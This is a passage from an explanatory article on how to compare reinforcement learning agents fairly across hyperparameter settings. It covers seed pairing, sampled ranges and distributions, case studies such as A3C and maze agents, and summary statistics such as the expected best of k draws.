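| Adam's ε, a constant that stops the optimiser dividing by almost zero | Best below 0.00015 | Best at 0.015 |
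| Update period, the steps between network updates | 1 is best, 6 is poor | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Update horizon, the steps of real reward in each target | Best around 10 | Best at low values, 1 for DER |
| Width of the convolutional layers, relative to the default | 0.25 is worst | 0.25 is best |
| Layer normalisation in the dense layers | Worse than no normalisation | Best option |

The first row is surprising because researchers rarely tune Adam's ε at all.

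The best setting also varied by game. For DrQ(ε) at 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and worst in nearly every other game. For DER, the usual discount factor of 0.99 was best in 12 games and worst in PrivateEye. The largest effects were for DER on Gopher, where changing the update horizon from its default of 10 to 1 raised the return about 28-fold, and separate changes to the weight decay, discount factor and batch size each raised it by a factor of 4.5 to 5.

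THC scores were highest between games, partly because the comparison covered 26 games but only two agents and two training lengths. The score depends on the gap between a value's best and worst rank, which can grow but not shrink as experiments are added. With five seeds, some of the "best" values must also have been lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain a 28-fold gain or a value that moves from worst to best, so the individual reversals are stronger evidence than the THC scores.

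These results suggest that tuning on three to five games is unreliable. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single setting will perform strongly in every environment. So if one algorithm beats another at one standard setting after 400,000 frames, that is weak evidence that it would also win after 40 million, even on the same games.

### The case for a fixed setting

Testing agents at one fixed setting takes less computing time than testing them at several. On the graphics processors that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used, one run of 40 million frames took one to two days. Comparing two agents on 26 games with five seeds takes 260 such runs, or 260 to 520 days of processor time, and each additional setting adds the same amount. A lab limited to 260 runs can compare the agents fairly clearly at one setting or only roughly across many.

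An experiment that repeats one standard setting is also easy to reproduce. Another lab can repeat it using the same hyperparameter values, code version and seeds, and there are no sampling ranges to disagree about.

Many people install a library, run the defaults and never tune anything. They want to know which agent will do better at those defaults, and $\Delta(h_0)$ measures this if their task resembles the one in the experiment. Researchers can also choose defaults more carefully, for example by averaging over a large sweep.

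This design works best for comparing agents that differ by a small change. If two agents differ only in one added training objective, a setting that is good for one is probably decent for the other, as it was for DER and DrQ(ε). The design works much less well for comparing distantly related algorithms, such as PPO and SAC.

### Sharing seeds between agents

Researchers can sometimes get a clearer result from the same number of runs by giving both agents the same seeds. Replica 1 of each agent starts from seed 1, replica 2 from seed 2, and so on. They then average the $n$ differences within pairs.

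The method comes from simulation studies, where it is called common random numbers. Its value depends on whether a seed that is lucky for one agent is also lucky for the other. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the two agents' scores tend to rise and fall together across seeds, and zero when the agents use separate seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves this relation for simulations in which the seed controls a whole training run.

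Suppose both standard deviations are 20 and there are ten seeds. With separate seeds, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{800/10}$, or 8.9. If the seeds are shared and the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 200 and the standard error falls to 6.3, the same improvement as doubling the number of runs. If the correlation is −0.3, sharing seeds raises the standard error to 10.2. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies shared seeds in the training of language-model agents, also gives a counterexample to the claim that they always reduce variance.

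In reinforcement learning, the correlation between runs that share a seed may be weak. Two agents with the same seed may begin in the same state, but once they act differently, they use random numbers in a different order, so the same number no longer determines the same event for both. The same seed also gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different shapes. Sharing seeds should help most when the seed fixes something that matters throughout training, such as the layout of a maze. One way to keep the random draws aligned is to tie each one to a particular event in the environment instead of its place in the sequence.

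Corazza and colleagues ran all five agents with the same 50 seeds. For a given seed, every agent starts from the same state of the random number generator, although the two DQN agents first set aside a separate stream for their networks' starting weights. The researchers averaged the 50 paired differences and bootstrapped the intervals. The average difference in final score between the agent that discovers the pattern and the agent that knows it was −0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +0.2.

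The published figures suggest that pairing the seeds narrowed the interval only slightly. Each agent's average has an interval of about ±0.3 points, so with separate seeds the interval for the difference between them would have been roughly ±0.4, compared with the reported ±0.3. In the other task, a medical treatment simulation, both calculations give about ±0.2. These comparisons are rough because the figures are rounded.

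Pairing also has a small drawback. The interval is based on $n$ differences instead of $2n$ separate scores, so its multiplier is larger. With five seeds, the multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78, which makes the interval 20% wider if the correlation is zero. With 50 seeds, the increase is negligible. Sharing seeds does not address the choice of setting, because every pair still uses $h_0$.

### Moving hyperparameters around the default

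Some papers run the main comparison at one setting, then raise and lower a few hyperparameters to check whether the result still holds. This approach falls between the two designs.

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bachrach, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to form teams and divide a reward. A trained agent earned on average 0.203 of the reward, against 0.178 for a hand-written bot that bargained according to its weight in the game. These agents used the first settings the researchers tried, without tuning. They then varied the learning rate, the layer sizes, the number of training rounds and λ (which controls how far credit for a reward spreads back to earlier actions) by ±25%. The trained agents still beat the bots at the same level of statistical significance.

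The check is reassuring about small errors in the learning rate, but ±25% is a narrow range. The highest rate is 1.67 times the lowest, while the random search for A3C covered a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, ±25% spans about 11% of that search. Bachrach and colleagues report only that the lead stayed statistically significant, so it may have shrunk. The bots also had a constant that set how sharply they responded to a bad offer, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning it might have made the bots stronger.

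*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) trains robot policies partly on video from a learned simulator and adds a rule for how far to trust that simulator. The researchers varied the sharpness of the rule and the weight of one part of the simulator's training objective, one at a time, multiplying each by 0.5, 1 and 2. The average success rate moved by at most 1.4 points. Every setting beat a control without the trust rule by at least 1.8 points, compared with 3.5 points at the default.

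This shows that the method does not depend on a lucky choice of those two values. The check did not vary the learning rate, so the control might catch up at a different one. The researchers say that the result does not imply robustness to "arbitrary joint changes".

Joint changes matter because hyperparameters interact. Take the one-weight learning problem again, where each update is $w \leftarrow (1 - \eta c)\,w$, with $c$ now a loss weight that the researcher chooses. The default is $\eta = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. Starting from $w = 1$, the distance from the best value of 0 after ten updates is:

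| | $c$ halved | $c$ at default | $c$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ halved | 0.08 | 0.003 | Almost 0 |
| $\eta$ at default | 0.003 | Almost 0 | 0.11 |
| $\eta$ doubled | Almost 0 | 0.11 | 14,117 |

Varying one value at a time covers only the middle row and the middle column. Every result there is good, so a researcher would report that learning is robust to halving or doubling either value. Doubling both makes learning diverge, because only the product $\eta c$ matters and the threshold for divergence is 2.

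Changing one hyperparameter at a time can also miss good settings, as may have happened with PPO's larger network. It also doesn't show how separate gains combine. On Gopher, the four improvements to DER and a roughly twofold gain from changing Adam's ε would multiply to more than 5,000-fold if they were independent. Several of these changes probably fix the same problem, but only runs that combine them could show which.

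With three values per hyperparameter, a one-at-a-time check of four hyperparameters covers 9 of 81 settings. For ten hyperparameters, it covers 21 of 59,049.

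## Sampling hyperparameters at random from standard ranges

No lab can train agents at all 59,049 settings, but it can train them at 64 settings drawn at random and average the scores. The precision of that average depends on the number of draws and how much the scores vary, and barely on how many settings exist. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 across settings, 64 draws give a standard error of $20/\sqrt{64}$, or 2.5, whether there are 59,049 settings or a million. Each draw also changes every hyperparameter at once, so failures caused by a combination of changes, like the one from doubling both the learning rate and the loss weight, turn up about as often as they occur in the ranges.

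### The procedure

The sampled-setting design has six steps:

1. List the hyperparameters to sample and fix all the others.
2. Give each listed hyperparameter a range, the same one for every agent that has it.
3. Choose a distribution over each range, which determines how often each value comes up.
4. Draw $n$ settings. Each draw picks a value for every listed hyperparameter.
5. Train one replica at each setting, or a small group with different seeds, and reduce each replica to a score.
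6. Compare the agents' whole sets of scores.

If $D$ stands for the combined distribution from steps 2 and 3, the average difference between two agents estimates

$$\Delta(D) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\left[\mu_A(h) - \mu_B(h)\right]$$

The fixed-setting design is the special case in which $D$ puts all its weight on $h_0$.

Step 1 matters because any hyperparameter left out of the sampling stays at its default. Sampling only the learning rate can miss other influential hyperparameters. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm on the 54 Atari games, but the most influential hyperparameter varied more on the study's robot and navigation tasks. For ACT, which learns from recorded demonstrations, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon mattered more on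 several tasks, including a simulated kitchen.

In step 4, a researcher can give both agents the same drawn settings, much as replicas can share seeds. A learning rate that ruins one agent often ruins the other, so this pairing reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. In step 5, a replica that crashes because its weights blow up still needs a score, usually the lowest possible one. Leaving such replicas out would favour whichever agent crashes most often.

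### Choosing a distribution for each hyperparameter

Suppose the learning rate has a range of 0.00001 to 0.01. The obvious choice is a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. It gives a poor spread, because most of the numbers between 0.00001 and 0.01 are above 0.001:

| Learning rate | Share of draws, uniform | Share of draws, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.9% | 33.3% |
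| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 90.1% | 33.3% |

Of 64 uniform draws, about 58 would land in the bottom row and only about six in the middle one, which contains PPO's usual 0.0003. A log-uniform distribution fixes this by making each factor of ten equally likely. Each learning rate is $10^u$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between −5 and −2, so $u = -3.5$ gives 0.00032. This suits the learning rate, which multiplies every correction. Going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 doubles the corrections, and so does going from 0.001 to 0.002.

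The sampling distribution matters for other hyperparameters too, including the discount factor $\gamma$, even though its typical ranges are narrow. Kleuker and colleagues drew it uniformly between 0.95 and 0.995, which corresponds to horizons of 20 to 200 steps. Only 11% of uniform draws give a horizon above 100 steps, and drawing $1-\gamma$ log-uniformly instead would raise that share to 30%. Neither choice is wrong, but a task with distant rewards would look harder under uniform sampling.

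*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) used a typical mixture of distributions in its random searches. It drew learning rates log-uniformly, a whole-number threshold uniformly over the integers, and most other hyperparameters uniformly, including the entropy coefficient, which ranged from 0 to 0.1. About 90% of draws from that range exceed 0.01, the value that Schulman and colleagues used for PPO on Atari. A log-uniform distribution would cover small coefficients better but could never produce zero, which is a sensible value because some tasks don't need an entropy bonus. One solution is to draw log-uniformly but set the coefficient to zero in a stated share of the draws.

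For choices without a numerical scale, such as the network's activation function, researchers usually make every option equally likely. All of these distributions describe how plausible a researcher finds each value without knowing the right one, so two reasonable researchers may choose different distributions.

### Random draws, grids and Sobol sequences

The traditional alternative to random sampling is a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared the two methods on neural networks outside reinforcement learning. Random search over the same ranges found models at least as good as the grid's in a small fraction of the computing time.

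Random sampling can find good settings in fewer runs than a grid because usually only a few hyperparameters matter, and which ones matter differs from problem to problem. Suppose a researcher has nine runs to tune two hyperparameters, but only the learning rate matters. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while random sampling tests nine. If the good rates occupy a tenth of the range, at an unknown place, an evenly spaced grid has about a 33% chance of including one, compared with $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%, for random sampling.

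Bergstra and Bengio wanted to find a good setting, whereas the sampled-setting design compares agents over all the settings. Random draws have a further advantage for this comparison because they estimate the average over the entire range, while a grid gives the average over only the values the researcher picked. If the draws are independent, the usual formula gives the standard error. A researcher can also add draws later, but adding a few runs to a grid upsets its balance.

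Random draws can also be uneven by chance. If ten values are drawn from a range divided into ten equal slices, 3.5 of the slices stay empty on average. Low-discrepancy sequences spread the draws more evenly, as Criteo AI Lab's *Hyper-parameter optimization algorithms* notes. The first 64 points of the Sobol sequence, a common choice, put exactly one point into each of 64 equal slices of every hyperparameter's range, which is presumably why Kleuker and colleagues drew 64 settings per task for most of their agents. The even spread applies to each hyperparameter separately, and coverage of combinations remains thin when there are many hyperparameters. The draws are also no longer independent, so the ordinary standard error is only approximate and tends to be too large.

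### From A3C's learning rates to 64 replicas per agent

Mnih and colleagues compared A3C at the best five of 50 random learning rates with DQN at one fixed setting, and their experiments also include an early robustness test. They trained A3C and three related algorithms on five Atari games, with 50 replicas of each algorithm on each game. Each replica had its own random starting weights and its own learning rate, drawn log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.01. The discount factor stayed at 0.99 and the entropy coefficient at 0.01.

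"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" plotted each A3C replica's score against its learning rate. Each rate had only one replica, so a single bad score could come from the rate or from an unlucky seed. A cluster of low scores at one end of the plot suggests that the rate was the cause, while an isolated low score among high ones suggests the seed. On each game, A3C had a wide band of learning rates in which all the replicas did well, and almost no replica in these bands scored zero.

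To compare three optimisers, Mnih and colleagues also sorted each one's 50 final scores from best to worst and plotted them as a curve. The left end of the curve shows how well the optimiser can do with a lucky draw, and a flat curve means that most draws do about equally well. RMSProp with running statistics shared between the parallel copies of the agent tended to have the flattest curves, followed by RMSProp without sharing. Gradient descent with momentum was the least robust.

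These results show that A3C tolerated different learning rates when the entropy coefficient was 0.01. Learning rate was the only hyperparameter sampled, so the results don't show how A3C would do at other coefficients. For their simulated robot tasks, Mnih and colleagues widened the learning rate range to between 0.00001 and 0.1 and again found a broad band of good rates on nearly every task.

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) extended the method in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*. Their agents had to find a goal in a 3D maze, return to it after being moved to a random spot, and repeat this until time ran out. The basic agents, A3C with and without a memory, received only camera images. A third, Nav A3C, had a larger memory and also received its velocity, last action and last reward.

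The new idea was to add auxiliary tasks, which are extra training objectives that earn no reward. One was to predict a coarse map of distances to the walls from the camera image, and another was to predict whether the agent had visited its current location before. Both provide a training signal at every step, while rewards in a maze are rare. The hope was that learning about distance and place would help the network learn to navigate faster.

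For each combination of agent and maze, Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 replicas, sampling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and the entropy coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.001. They sorted the replicas by AUC from highest to lowest, as Mnih and colleagues had done with final scores. On the three mazes they plotted, the agents with auxiliary tasks scored high in more of their replicas. They took this as a hint that auxiliary tasks make learning more robust to hyperparameter choice.

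Mirowski and colleagues sampled learning rates that span a factor of five, about a third of the range in the A3C search on a logarithmic scale. Their largest entropy coefficient is a tenth of the one A3C used on Atari. Their plots therefore show robustness to moderate changes around values that probably already worked. They also describe the draws in one place as categorical, meaning picks from a list, and in another as coming from an interval, so someone repeating the experiment would have to guess the exact distribution.

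Faster learning raises AUC, and an agent with an auxiliary task gets about twice as many updates from the same experience. To test whether this explained the gap, Mirowski and colleagues trained the plain A3C agent with memory for twice as long on their hardest maze. Its score rose from 57 to 90, still below the 103 that the agent with distance prediction reached in half the time. Extra updates therefore account for some of the advantage but probably not all of it.

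The paper's main tables take a different approach from the sorted plots, because they average only the best five of the 64 replicas:

| Maze | Nav A3C, AUC of best five | Nav A3C with distance prediction, AUC of best five |
|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 143.3 | 203.5 |
| Small maze, fixed goal | 60.1 | 104.3 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | 59.9 | 157.6 |
| Small maze, random goal | 45.5 | 71.1 |
| Large maze, random goal | 37.0 | 82.1 |

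These gaps are large and all in the same direction, but they measure how well each agent can do after a search over 64 settings. They are weak evidence about robustness, because averaging only the best few scores favors agents whose scores vary a lot. For example, if two agents have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 10 and 20, their best five scores out of 64 average about 68 and 86. The sorted curves show the other 59 replicas, but this paper includes them only in the appendix.

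The two columns also differ in reward clipping. The plain agent trained on clipped rewards, which count a goal worth 10 points the same as an apple worth 1, while the agent with distance prediction trained on unclipped rewards. Mirowski and colleagues clipped the plain agent's rewards because the plain agents learned unstably without clipping. Giving each agent the rewards that suit it is reasonable for a test of best performance, but some of the gap may come from the rewards and not from the auxiliary task.

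### Sampling dozens of design choices at once

The same method can compare design choices as well as agents. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built a single PPO-like program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. The choices included the training objective for the policy, the method of estimating advantages, and the size of the network's starting weights, as well as the usual hyperparameters.

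Sampling all the choices together produced agents that made little or no progress, probably because most settings included at least one value that prevents learning. If each of 50 choices has a 5% chance of drawing such a value, only 8% of settings avoid them all, compared with 60% for ten choices. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore split the choices into eight groups that they expected to interact, such as those concerning network architecture. In each experiment they sampled one group and kept the rest at a good base setting, close to PPO's defaults. They put the learning rate in every group because it interacts with many other choices.

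In the experiment on policy objectives, for example, the researchers drew 2,000 settings for each robot from lists of values, with every value equally likely. The lists covered six objectives, the hyperparameters specific to each objective, five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003, and the number of passes over each batch of experience. They trained each setting with three seeds, 30,000 agents in all. To score a setting, they averaged each seed's returns over training and took the median of the three averages.

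They then analysed the results one choice at a time. First, they took all the configurations with a given value, such as PPO's objective, and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This estimates how well a researcher would do after committing to that value and tuning everything else in the group with about 20 random draws, since 20 draws have a 64% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. Second, they took the best 5% of all configurations and counted how often each value occurred. If a choice has four equally likely values and doesn't affect the score, each should appear in about a quarter of these configurations, so a value that appears in most of them probably matters.

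Each of the 2,000 settings has a learning rate, an objective and a number of passes, so the same runs can be used to study all three choices. Varying one choice at a time would take many more runs, because each choice would need its own.

PPO's objective did better than the others on four of the five robots, and was among the best on HalfCheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that, because they drew each objective's own hyperparameters at random, their method may favour objectives that tolerate bad values over ones that are sensitive but easy to tune. So they repeated the analysis with each objective's main hyperparameter at its best value. PPO's objective still did best on the two hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid, and was among the best on the other three.

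This check was necessary because the ranges differed greatly in width. PPO's clipping limit ran from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of five around its usual value of 0.2. The main hyperparameter of a rival objective called AWR ran from 0.0001 to 0.3, a factor of 3,000, and that of another, V-MPO, covered a factor of 10,000. A random draw was therefore much more likely to be sensible for PPO. Choosing the best value for each objective removes most of this advantage but leaves smaller samples. Each objective got about 333 settings per robot. For V-MPO these were spread over nine values, or about 37 settings per value, and the 95th percentile of 37 scores depends on the best two or three.

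PPO had a second advantage that the check does not remove, because all the unsampled choices stayed near PPO's defaults. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out in its favour that PPO's original paper did not include Ant or Humanoid, so nobody had tuned the defaults for those environments. They also say they are not trying to show that one objective is better in general, because some of the others were designed for different conditions.

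Sampling widely also means that most agents perform poorly. In the experiment on objectives, the best setting on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, scored 1,351, but 90% of settings scored below about 460. With such data, analyzing ordinary settings can easily give different answers from analyzing the top few. Andrychowicz and colleagues analyzed the top settings because they wanted to advise people who tune hyperparameters. After finding in the first architecture experiment that separate networks for the policy and the value estimate usually beat a shared one, they reran the experiment with only separate networks, to avoid basing their other conclusions on bad agents.

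Making the starting weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the agent's first actions hardly depend on what it observes, improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Few papers mention this choice. In a fixed-setting comparison between two published agents, it would have raised the score of whichever agent's code used small weights.

### How ranges can decide the winner

The result of a sampled-setting comparison holds for the ranges that the researcher chose. In the following invented example, agents C and D each have a best learning rate, and D's is higher:

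| Learning rate | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.0003 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.003 | 10 | 90 |

A researcher who samples the three middle rates finds C ahead of D, by 86.7 to 76.7. With all five rates, D wins by 70 to 64, and with three rates centred on 0.001, D wins by 90 to 60. Widening the range lowers both agents' scores, but C's falls more. Moving the centre reverses the order even when the width stays the same. The ranking therefore depends on the chosen range, and Kleuker and colleagues give the same warning about their own ranges.

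The ranges also affect which hyperparameters seem important, since any hyperparameter can seem unimportant if its range is narrow enough. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured how much two hyperparameters, the learning rate and a temperature, affected agents that learn from recorded data. The learning rate had the larger effect, but the two were sampled from different ranges. According to the paper, the finding therefore applies only to the sampled ranges, and claims about intrinsic importance would need comparable ones.

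There is no neutral way to choose the ranges. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) found that the performance of random search depends critically on the boundaries of the ranges, which are hard to set without knowing the problem. The researchers tried to learn good boundaries from half of a set of 1,162 optimisation tasks. Ranges wide enough to include the best setting of every task covered nearly all of the original space. Trimming the extremes cut the volume by more than 90%, which made the search much faster but left out the best settings of some tasks.

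A few safeguards reduce the problem, and most of them cost little.

**A fair comparison needs the same range for every hyperparameter the agents share.** Otherwise the result may reflect how well the researcher guessed each agent's best region. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003 in one case and from 0.00005 to 0.001 in another. Different ranges are fine for tuning, which aims to find a good setting for each method, but comparing average scores over them would mean little.

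Identical ranges do not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same value can affect agents differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that adding momentum of 0.9 to the RMSProp optimiser makes its steps about ten times as large. An agent with momentum therefore needs a learning rate about ten times lower than one without. A shared range has to be wide enough to include good learning rates for both.

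**Readers need to know where the ranges are centred, and why.** A range centred on a setting tuned for the baseline makes the test harder for the new agent, so a win for the new agent is more convincing. Centring on the new agent's tuned setting has the opposite effect. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) compared its own algorithm, BDPI, with DQN, PPO and others at random settings, using ranges that included every setting the literature had reported as good for any task. This protects established algorithms well, but it is less useful for judging a new one, whose good settings only its designers know.

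If an agent's best settings cluster near one end of a range, better ones may lie outside it. One check is to take the best ten of 100 settings and see where their learning rates fall. If the learning rate made no difference, about two of the ten would fall in the top fifth of the range, and the chance of six or more would be only 0.6%, so finding six or more suggests that the range stops too low. In the example above, a researcher who sampled only the three middle rates would see D's best score at the highest of them and should extend the range upwards for both agents.

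**Repeating the analysis on narrower ranges** needs no new training, since the researcher can discard the draws that fall outside the narrower ranges and compare the agents again. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* did this with two trims, and each algorithm's most important hyperparameter stayed the same. The method leaves few draws when there are many hyperparameters. Cutting a tenth from each end of four ranges keeps 41% of the settings, and doing so for ten ranges keeps only 11%. Widening a range requires new runs, so it's better to start with wide ranges and narrow them later.

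Researchers should also set the ranges before seeing scores on the tasks in the comparison. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* recommends keeping the tasks used for development separate from those used for evaluation. The same logic applies to ranges. Adjusting them after each round of results is a form of tuning, and it is harder to notice because no single setting stands out.

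### Agents with extra hyperparameters

New agents often have more hyperparameters than the baseline. In the maze experiments, every agent had a learning rate and an entropy coefficient, and each auxiliary task added a coefficient that weighted its objective. The agent with all the auxiliary tasks had three of these coefficients, each with three possible values, giving 27 combinations. Its 64 replicas averaged only two or three per combination, even ignoring differences in learning rate.

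The number of draws needed for the same coverage rises quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Suppose an agent does well only when every hyperparameter is in the middle third of its range. With two hyperparameters, one draw in nine is good, so 64 draws include about seven good settings. With five, one draw in 243 is good, and the chance that 64 draws include any good setting is 23%.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. The extra hyperparameters are a burden for someone who will use the agent on a new task without tuning, and a lower average score correctly reflects that. But if the question is whether distance prediction helps at all, a poor average may only mean that most of the coefficients were unsuitable. In that case, one can look at the results for each coefficient separately, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for the objectives.

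Extra draws make it more likely that the best setting turns up, and they make the analysis of each coefficient more precise. They don't change the expected average, because the share of bad settings in the ranges stays the same. Another option is to fix the extra coefficients at their recommended values and sample only the shared hyperparameters. This keeps the coverage equal, but it gives the new agent the benefit of its designers' tuning, which the baseline may not have had on those tasks.

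### Random draws and real tuning

The average score over random settings doesn't describe the agent that most people who need a working one would use, because they try several settings and keep the best. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training agents to find weaknesses in computer networks, shows how much effort this can take. Its developers ran at least 275 trials per algorithm, with a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. They retested the five most promising settings with five seeds each, picked the best and most stable, and repeated this selection for every network size. They also tuned PPO first and used the results to narrow the ranges for the other methods.

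Jordan and colleagues reply that tuning is not always possible. A simulator may be slow or may not exist, and trying a bad policy on real equipment can be dangerous or expensive. An agent then has to work with little or no tuning, so its performance at random settings is informative. They acknowledge that random draws will sometimes make an algorithm diverge, but in their view this only shows that nobody yet knows how to set its hyperparameters automatically, so a user with a new problem would struggle too.

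One could also evaluate the tuning itself by treating the search and the agent as one procedure and repeating it many times. Jordan and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, which Dabney proposed in 2014. It requires a lot of computation, because repeating a search of $N$ runs $T$ times takes $T \times N$ runs and yields only $T$ independent scores. Fifty repetitions of a search with 275 trials would take 13,750 runs for each algorithm and task. In the sampled-setting design, every run yields its own score.

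The same random draws can also approximate a small amount of tuning. In the first invented comparison, agent A scored 40, 100 and 30 at three learning rates and agent B scored 90, 90 and 85. Someone who tries $k$ randomly drawn rates and keeps the best one can expect the following scores:

| Rates tried | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
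| 4 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| 5 | 92.1 | 90.0 |

B is better with up to four tries, and A is better with five or more. The table assumes that each try gives an exact score. If the scores were noisy, the person tuning would sometimes keep the wrong rate, which would reduce A's performance far more than B's, and A would need more tries to overtake B.

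## How to summarise scores from many settings

An experiment that samples hyperparameter settings produces dozens of scores per agent, and which agent looks better can depend on how the researcher summarises them. For example, in the same table of scores, agent B led agent A with four tries but trailed with five.

### Ten settings on one task

Suppose a researcher trains two new agents, E and F, at ten random settings each and sorts the scores. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches an expert.

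| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent F | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

E is excellent at two settings and poor at most of the others, while F is decent at nearly all of them. The common summaries disagree about which agent is better:

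| Summary | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten settings | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Mean of the best two | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mean of the best five | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Share of settings above 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| Share of settings above 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| Expected best of two draws | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Expected best of five draws | 0.83 | 0.68 |

A sorted score curve plots every score in order, as Mirowski and colleagues did for their maze agents. If the horizontal axis runs from 0% to 100% of settings, agents with different numbers of sampled settings can share one plot, and the area under each curve is the agent's mean score. Jordan and colleagues recommend the same plot drawn from lowest to highest. In their view, publishing only the tuned runs shows "what an algorithm can achieve not what it is likely to achieve".

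Sorting removes the link between scores and settings. The third-best scores of E and F may come from very different learning rates, so the gap between the curves at that point doesn't compare E and F at the same setting. The curve also looks the same whether F's six best settings are close together or scattered across the ranges, so someone with a working setting can't use it to judge whether a small change is safe.

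The mean over settings estimates the score a person can expect from drawing one setting at random and not tuning. A few extreme scores can dominate it. If F's worst setting had diverged and scored −3 instead of 0.35, its mean would fall from 0.55 to 0.22, below E's, with the other nine scores unchanged. The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the scores, so extreme scores affect it less.

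The mean of the top *k* scores estimates performance after tuning, but it depends heavily on *k*. E scores higher than F when *k* is 2 but lower when *k* is 5. For a fixed *k*, the mean also tends to rise as the search grows, because the top *k* are a smaller fraction of the settings tried. In the earlier bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 10, the best five of 64 averaged about 68, and the best five of 640 would average about 77 for the same agent. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found this effect in models chosen by their validation scores, and concluded that researchers should not report only the best model.

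Averaging a fixed share of the settings avoids this problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a study of agents that learn from recorded data, averaged the scores of the top 25% of settings for each agent and dataset. As a check, the researchers also retrained each agent's 95th-percentile setting with five new seeds. The two methods ranked the agents almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94 on one overall measure and 0.83 on another. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For nine agents, which form 36 pairs, 0.94 means that the rankings disagree about one pair, and 0.83 means that they disagree about three.

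The share of settings that score above a threshold τ estimates the chance that a random setting will do so. Plotting this share for every τ gives the performance profile, which for a single task is the sorted score curve with its axes swapped. A single threshold can be chosen to favour one agent, as the table shows for 0.5 and 0.8, but the full profile lets readers see whether another threshold would change the result. If one agent's profile is higher at every τ, no threshold can reverse the result. If the profiles cross, as they do for E and F, the better agent depends on the score the user needs.

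### The best of *k* random draws

The expected best of *k* draws estimates the score from trying *k* random settings and keeping the best. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one draw scores $v$ or less, the probability that all *k* draws score $v$ or less is $F(v)^k$. *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on language-processing models, used this to estimate the expected best for every budget from a single round of random search, with no further training.

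The simplest way to estimate the expected best score from *k* tries is to treat the tries as random draws, with replacement, from the *n* observed scores. The estimate is then a weighted average in which the *i*-th lowest score has weight $(i/n)^k - ((i-1)/n)^k$. Agent A scored 30, 40 and 100, so for two tries the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 and the estimate is 72.2.

That calculation was right for agent A because the example had only three learning rates. If the three rates were a random sample from a wide range, the estimate would be too low, because it includes cases where both tries use the same setting. A better estimate would average the best score over all distinct pairs. Here the best scores are 40, 100 and 100, which average 80. The table for E and F uses this method. The estimate becomes noisy when *k* is close to *n*, since with *k* equal to *n* it is the highest score in the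 sample.

The curves for two agents often cross, so a comparison at a single tuning budget holds only for that budget. F leads E at one and two draws, but E leads at three, by 0.67 to 0.65. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) describes the same reversal for language models, where a small model may beat a larger one on a small tuning budget but lose to it on a large one.

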